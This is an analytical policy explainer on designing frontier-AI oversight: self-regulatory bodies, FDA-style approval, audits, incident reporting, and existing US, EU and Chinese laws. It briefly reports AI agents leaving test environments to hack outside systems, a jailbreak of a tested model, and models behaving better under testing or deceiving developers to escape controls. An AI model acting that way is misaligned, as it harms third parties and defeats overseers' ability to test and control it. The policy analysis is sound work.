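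Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a former Treasury official, criticised the FINRA model in September 2026, citing the history of financial crises. From 2004 the SEC ran a voluntary programme to supervise the largest American investment banks as whole companies. By 2008 it covered Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Within six months that year, JPMorgan rescued the collapsing Bear Stearns, Lehman went bankrupt and Merrill agreed to a sale. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme that September, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

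A government agency ran that programme, so it doesn't prove that industry bodies fail. But it is relevant to the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, because a company that can leave has leverage over its examiner. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the safety organisation LawZero, made a similar point, telling Kahn's readers that he understands the practical reasons for starting with voluntary participation but wants a precise timetable for making it compulsory.

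### Who should run the tests?

Thomas would have one organisation set standards and carry out examinations. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes splitting the work and the money three ways. Only non-industry money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

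The main precedent Nguyen and colleagues cite is the credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies to rate the bonds they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later failed. A majority of public governors gives some protection against such conflicts of interest, but Nguyen and colleagues note concerns that governors' interests can shift over time. They would also tie each developer's funding of the body to a multi-year commitment to give testers access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the developer couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access.

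This split would make it harder for companies to use their funding to win leniency, but updates to the standard would be somewhat slower, because an examiner who found a new kind of attack would have to persuade a separately funded group to change it. The split also depends on neutral funding, and Nguyen and colleagues do not name a donor. Congress could provide the money, but one of Thomas's reasons for having an SRO is to avoid unreliable congressional funding.

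The tests would also produce secrets of a kind FINRA has never held. If examiners learned that a model could break into a power grid, that finding would be useful to an enemy. A body with early access to every frontier model would also attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues want three levels of disclosure from the beginning: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group of cleared officials. Without these limits, they expect the government to classify more and more information.

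### Public power in private hands

American courts limit the authority of a body like FINRA. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a private organisation may help a government agency but may not exercise public power on its own. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set labour terms for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

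The main modern test of such an arrangement comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the power to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they conflicted with the statute. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rule-making arrangement but objected to enforcement, because the authority could investigate people and bring cases without the FTC's control. Two other appeals courts upheld the law.

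FINRA faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that had charged customers $5,000 a month to keep an account. FINRA tried to expel Alpine through a fast-track process, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this probably violated the doctrine, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had considered the case. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

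The Supreme Court was more permissive in a related case in June 2025, when it let a private company keep calculating what telephone companies owe for universal service because the FCC made the final decisions. It then told the appeals courts to reconsider the horse-racing cases in light of that ruling.

Thomas's design takes account of these decisions by having the supervisor approve the rules, hear appeals and bring its own cases when it chooses. Alpine's case still raises a problem for urgent orders. If the SRO refused to clear a model and the law banned its release without clearance, the developer would lose money from the first day, and a court might require the supervisor to review the refusal before it took effect. For a dangerous model, it is safer for the government agency to issue the urgent order itself, on the SRO's advice.

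The doctrine also weakens one of Thomas's main reasons for preferring an SRO. Now that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, he favors a private board as protection from political pressure. But the courts allow private rule-making only if a government agency can overrule it, and the president controls that agency. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency can edit the board's rules and require it to give reasons. Tight limits would protect the board but would also give opponents grounds to argue that a private body was in charge.

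Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examines the constitutional problem in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (August 2026). According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he finds the case for delegation serious because the government has less expertise than developers, moves slowly, and is poorly placed to fund the research needed for better tests. But he considers it incomplete because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

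Frazier also suggests that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than they would trust the US government. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would accept an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments. Both could be right if the evaluator were truly independent, which depends more on who pays for it and who appoints its board than on whether it is private.

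SAFA would avoid the constitutional problem because it would have no public power. It would raise an antitrust problem instead, since competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel even if their purpose is safety. Thomas proposes that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve the resulting standards, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that met them.

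## Would a drug-approval system work for AI models?

The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would keep a frontier model off the American market until it had passed a set of tests. Drug makers have worked under a similar rule since 1938. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe this kind of *approval regulation* as a combination of two powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Each power strengthens the other, since a company follows the testing rules because it can't sell without the results, and it tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers.

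### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising molecule first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA with a plan for trials in people, which may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

| Stage | Usual participants | Main question | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | What doses can people tolerate? | 52% |
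| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Are there signs that it works? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Does the evidence justify approval? | 91% |

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, published these percentages in a 2021 study of trials between 2011 and 2020. Together they imply that about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The successful drugs took 10.5 years on average.

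In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the new drug or a placebo or older treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who got what, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The company then sends the FDA all its evidence, and the agency usually takes about a year to decide. It also approves the label, which lists the drug's uses, doses and warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

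After approval, the company must report serious side effects. The FDA can require new warnings or further studies, or withdraw its approval. But follow-up is often poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises of further study.

Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues (2016) used confidential data from ten companies and estimated $2.6 billion for each approved drug. Olivier Wouters and colleagues (2020) used the public accounts of mostly smaller companies and got a median of about $1 billion. Both figures include spending on failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Regulation doesn't cause all of this cost, since a careful company would run some trials anyway.

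### Two disasters and two laws

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials seize mislabelled or contaminated medicines, but gave them no power to check medicines before they went on sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company sold the mixture without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

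A law Congress passed in 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

That law kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies. A German company had sold the sedative since 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the American application in 1960, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By late 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Officials counted 17 cases in the United States, some from samples the applicant had given to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research.

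In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it. Congress also gave the agency more control over trials and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Requiring this proof would not have stopped thalidomide, which did sedate people. But the FDA also applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

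### Did patients gain?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cost patients more than it saved them. American companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. He calculated that without the law the number would have stayed near 40 a year, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. He also found little sign that ineffective drugs had been a serious problem before the law. He concluded that its effect on patients was like that of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

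Critics objected that Peltzman counted a minor variation on an old pill the same as a breakthrough. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain, and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. By this measure the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a large effect that explains only part of the decline.

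The FDA also became slow, typically taking more than two years to review a new drug by the late 1980s. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for reviews and hire more staff with the money. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline, at first 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. Typical approval times fell to about a year by the end of the 1990s.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that this faster access saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took away at most 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that extra reviewers shortened reviews whoever paid their salaries, so Congress could have achieved much of the same speed by using taxes to hire more reviewers.

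The deadlines may have done harm. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched together in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at any other time, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers made some corrections but stood by the pattern. Difficult applications alone don't easily explain it, because applications that took even longer were presumably difficult too.

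An AI regulator with 30 days for each model and too few testers would face the same temptation to approve first and worry later.

### When is a month's delay worth it?

Suppose a month's delay to a new model costs its developer and users $2 billion. The model has a 3 per cent chance of a fault that would cause $100 billion of harm, and a month of testing has a half chance of catching it. The expected saving is

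0.5 × 0.03 × $100 billion = $1.5 billion,

so the test is not worth the wait. If the fault would cause $200 billion of harm, the saving is $3 billion and the test is worth it. The two sides balance at about $133 billion.

| Harm from the fault | Expected saving from testing | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion |
| $133 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | About even |
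| $200 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Gain of $1 billion |

Changing any of these numbers can change the answer. If the test catches 80 per cent of faults, the saving at $100 billion of harm rises to $2.4 billion, which makes a month's delay worthwhile. An equally good test that takes two weeks is also worthwhile, because the delay costs only $1 billion. If the chance of a fault is 1 per cent instead of 3, the harm would have to reach $400 billion to justify a month's delay.

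Tests also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models and each false alarm delays release by another three months, the expected cost of delay rises by about $290 million and the break-even harm to about $153 billion.

A developer would weigh the delay differently. It would lose sales during the month and give its competitors time to catch up, but other people would bear most of the $100 billion or $200 billion. This is the main reason to let somebody else make the decision. The same calculation supports exempting weaker models, which can do less damage.

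### What exactly would the regulator approve?

A drug is a particular molecule, the same in every pill. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model is not fixed in this way. Developers and customers can change its behaviour with further training. Customers can also put the model inside a program that gives it new abilities, as programmers did when they built AutoGPT.

Changes to an AI model cause two problems for an approval system. The regulator must determine which changes create a new product that needs another review, and whether evidence about one version applies to the next. When the FDA combines reports from thousands of patients, it can assume they all took the same drug. Reports from thousands of companies are much harder to combine when each company has modified the model.

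The FDA has partly solved the problem of updates for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to the software and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works because the device has a narrow purpose, such as finding tumours on a scan, so the company can measure whether an update made it worse. An equivalent plan for a frontier model could allow updates as long as the model stays below set scores on tests for dangerous abilities. But an update could leave those scores unchanged and still make the model easier to trick.

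A model's safety can also change even if the model stays the same. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tested Claude Fable 5 with government officials and says it received assurances that the model was safe. Another company then found a jailbreak, and the Commerce Department restricted the model in June. Drug labels can become outdated too, but patients don't search for ways to make their drugs dangerous, as some users do with AI models.

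Carpenter and Ezell also ask who should apply for approval. The company that offers a model to the public may have changed the model's safeguards, so a regulator might want to review that company as well as the original developer. But the company offering the model often knows little about how it was trained and has less money for tests than the developer. AI also has no profession comparable to the doctors and pharmacists who provide a further check on medicines after approval.

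### Harms with unknown odds

Drug reviewers know much of what to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, so scientists have standard measurements of liver damage and decades of data on how often it becomes serious. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk, which has known odds, from *uncertainty*, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may be worse than uncertain, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

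Drug-style trials would not measure how well an AI model resists deliberate misuse. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, assuming that the trial's patients resemble future ones. Testers could try 3,000 ordinary requests on a model and draw a similar conclusion about ordinary requests. That conclusion would not cover a criminal, who may try thousands of variations until one works, then share it with others.

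AI companies use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with stress tests at banks, which are useful but cover only scenarios somebody has thought of. Supervisors ran such tests on the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a molecule, a model can also behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell suggest combining red teaming with studies of a model's internal workings and trials in isolated computer systems.

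Harm from AI can also cross borders. If a country approves a bad heart medicine, most of the damage falls on its own patients. A model approved in one country could help someone attack computers in another, so national approval offers less protection than it does for drugs. Developers might also move to countries with easier rules. As an encouraging precedent, Carpenter and Ezell mention that European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but later became stricter, rather than causing American standards to fall. They also note that the largest training runs need so much computing power that data-centre companies could help a regulator find them.

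Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval may not yet exist for frontier AI, and that the biggest obstacle may be the lack of agreed signs of catastrophic risk. They don't think this is permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop and depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Lighter rules, such as mandatory reporting, could help AI testing mature in the same way. But drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators might not get a chance to apply what they learn from the worst AI disasters.

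### Evidence as well as permission

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, considers the comparison with drug approval too blunt. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style review would work best for applications, such as a program that screens job applicants, because a reviewer can check whether the product does what its maker promises. For the general models these applications are built on, it suggests that bank regulators' methods for systemic risk may be more useful. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

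AI Now also thinks people undervalue the information that the approval process produces. Drug companies learned how their products worked partly because they needed that evidence to sell the drugs. The FDA then passed much of it on to doctors, patients and scientists. AI developers have less reason to publish what they know, so a duty to document their models could be valuable even if the regulator had no veto.

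Another lesson from drug approval is to measure benefits along with harms. FDA reviewers approve cancer drugs with terrible side effects if patients live longer, but many people debating AI take its benefits for granted or ignore them. In the worked example, the $2 billion cost of delay was not based on any evidence. A regulator making a real decision would need evidence about what people gain from a new model compared with the one they already use. It could not judge every use of a general model, but it could ask for proof of the claims a developer makes to customers.

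The AI Now Institute warns that the FDA's authority is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards. It also warns that company fees pay for faster reviews but give companies leverage, because the agency must account to them for its budget. Doctors and insurers can reject a poor drug even if the FDA has approved it, and the institute would like AI buyers to be similarly willing to reject poor products.

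### From "proven safe" to the power to block

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said future AI models that create vulnerabilities should be released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described plans for a vetting system to protect business and government networks from AI-assisted hacking.

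Hassett's standard was stricter than the FDA's. The agency weighs a drug's benefits and harms for a particular use, and nobody could prove a general-purpose model safe for every use. The White House soon softened his remark, and the June executive order made testing voluntary. Tech Policy Press criticised the related idea of giving intelligence agencies early access to new models. It argued that an agency would learn what a model can do from a classified evaluation, but that the evaluation would not amount to a safety review for the public.

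In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his main model. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. But Amodei wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. He wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI will overload the system unless regulators accept faster kinds of evidence.

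Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
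- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to seek these penalties in court and forbid it from relying on its own opinion of the risk.

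Anthropic's framework is weaker than drug approval. A drug company must wait for permission, whereas the framework does not clearly require an outside evaluation to finish before each release. It resembles the American drug law of 1938, under which a company could sell a new drug if the regulator did not object in time. The ban on relying on the agency's own opinion also limits what the agency can do. Kelsey held up thalidomide because she found the company's evidence unconvincing. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's safeguards, an official with similar doubts would need an evaluator to share them.

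Aviation certification has a good safety record, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, the factory and each finished aircraft, and it can ground a whole fleet. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking because they know the design best. Boeing presented the MAX as a variant of an aircraft from the 1960s, so the review concentrated on what had changed. One change was software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the final version. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. An AI regulator would also depend on developers to explain which changes matter, and it would have far more changes to review.

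### A test that cannot block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, would require developers to let CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend improvements but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

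Publishing government testers' findings would put some pressure on developers, since business customers might avoid a model the testers had criticised. But the people at risk from a dangerous model may not be its customers, and a developer in close competition with rivals might release the model despite the criticism.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, argues that the deadline makes the rule only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, also notes that several of the risks CAISI would test for have no agreed measure. OpenAI wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks, and Khan worries that if Congress removed those laws before CAISI was ready, neither system would work for a while.

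Evidence on FDA deadlines supports Khan's concern. FDA reviewers felt pressure even though a missed deadline did not put the drug on sale. Under OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline would allow the model's release, so a developer could gain by submitting a complicated model when CAISI was busiest. A short extension, with published reasons, would reduce that risk without allowing endless delay.

OpenAI's position changed in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. These requirements included compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Alignment means that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A gate could require a model to pass the evaluation,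 or only require the developer to carry one out.

### Mandatory vetting

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published in August by the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for an independent evaluation of whether each new frontier model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing any that fail. Decisions to block would expire after a set time, and evaluation would continue after release.

| | New drug | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, June | Third Way, August |
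|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company, under FDA rules | Developer and an outside evaluator | CAISI | CAISI or licensed private verifiers |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | Yes, in listed situations | No | Yes |
| If the reviewer is late | Company waits | Not specified | Developer may release | Not specified |

Sexton sees drawbacks in both government and private testers. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but government agencies can be slow, and a president could use the testing power to punish a company. Private verifiers would be less exposed to White House influence, but developers would pay them, so they might approve models without real scrutiny. Either way, Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget far too small and wants at least $100 million a year. The FDA collects more than $1 billion a year in drug-review fees alone.

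There is good experimental evidence on private inspectors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to recheck than a model's dangers, but random assignment would still prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests random assignment and pooled funding as options in its framework.

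### Delay, politics and the replies

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter *Out of Control*, opposes the whole idea. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for deaths while a good one waits for approval. Its main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that Americans got years after Europeans, a delay it estimates caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. It also argues that delaying a general-purpose model would hold back medicine, computer security and many other fields.

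The point about blame is sound, and the FDA's slowness in the 1980s supports it. The comparison of years with months is less convincing, because the 10 to 15 years include discovery and laboratory work. Human trials are slow largely because researchers must recruit patients and wait to see whether they recover, whereas testers can ask a model thousands of questions in a day. People waiting for a new model can also usually keep using the old one, while some patients have no other treatment. But short tests can't reveal harms that build up over months of use.

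Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects an approval agency to favour established companies and punish the president's opponents. But he thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse, because an agency created by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons, tie its decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public never learned what standard the model had failed or later met.

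Sexton agrees with much of this, but he wants the veto that Londoño dislikes. He says the government already has the power over releases that some people fear giving it, and that a law could make the use of that power more predictable. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Sexton also proposes releasing models in stages, giving them first to trusted defenders of power grids and other critical systems. Drug trials are also staged, with a few people taking a drug before many do. In the worked example, suppose early access recovers $600 million of the $2 billion that a month's delay costs. The remaining $1.4 billion is less than the $1.5 billion that testing saves, so the delay becomes worthwhile even when the fault would cause only $100 billion of harm. The gain would disappear if an early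 user leaked the model or used it for an attack.

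## Which of these tools do AI laws and bills already contain?

AI laws so far rely mainly on disclosure. The European Union, California and New York require developers to report serious accidents and explain how they manage their models' risks, and bills in the US Congress would add outside audits. China checks AI services before the public can use them, mostly to control the content they produce. The US government has formally declined to license AI models, but in June 2026 it temporarily kept one company's newest models off the market.

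### Safety plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a company-wide plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

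The developer largely decides what its plan promises, but it must follow the plan after publishing it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

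New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, but it does not provide for resident examiners or safety ratings. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

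The EU's AI Act requires more of developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which here means large-scale harm across the EU, such as help with making biological weapons. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Because the Act requires developers to reduce risks, a company can't comply just by following a weak plan.

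The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that seemingly small disagreements over such definitions have often held up legislation.

### Accident reports

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York requires them to do so within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also set a 72-hour limit.

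The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California counts the loss of control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also qualify. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any "loss of control" would trigger a report, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define the phrase, and a developer could argue that agents that went too far in a test were still under its control.

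The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, meaning those that lead to serious harm to people, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The scope of this duty is uncertain, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the consequences. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose and to give companies more reason to report voluntarily.

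### Inspections and audits

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of turnover. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

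The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that left their test environments and hacked other systems, as both companies have disclosed. Euronews reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission can't act on harm that a model does before release. A company would find it harder to claim the exemption if the agents ran on a model it was already selling.

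In the United States, developers have so far agreed to audits voluntarily. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

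This is roughly how American public companies have handled their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron fraud. But under that law an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, while the accord has no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

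Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. The accord says its steps might one day become law.

The FRONTIER Act would require the larger developers to undergo audits. Each tier in the table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

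| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Published safety plan, annual audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

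The auditor would check whether a developer had kept its own promises, while the verifier would judge whether the developer's plan, management and safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA applies a similar test to drugs, but a verifier would have to apply it to every use of a general-purpose model, and there is no agreed way to do that.

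Verifiers would have strong rights of access and would also examine models that a developer uses only internally. At least every six months, they would send a report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. A verifier would lose its licence if models it examined proved inadequately safe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

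Developers would still choose and pay both auditors and verifiers. The bill bars an auditor and the developer it audits from owning a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But a lenient firm might still win more business. Random assignment reduced this problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government staff carry out the first examinations, with a team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors of large banks. Private verifiers could later take over part of the work, and in the last phase the government would assign one of each developer's two verifiers. The proposal is much closer to prudential supervision than the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers can recommend corrections but can't order them.

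The FRONTIER Act leaves its new office short of resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, but the bill omits both. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a developer that learned to train dangerous models with less computing power could escape the rules.

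### Permission before release

China comes closest to requiring approval. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials test the service and the company waits for their consent, although the rules describe this as filing. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted 302 services.

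Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, companies must test a model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

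Most of the risks on the Chinese list concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. A model could therefore pass and still be good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover an accident during an internal test.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review. It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

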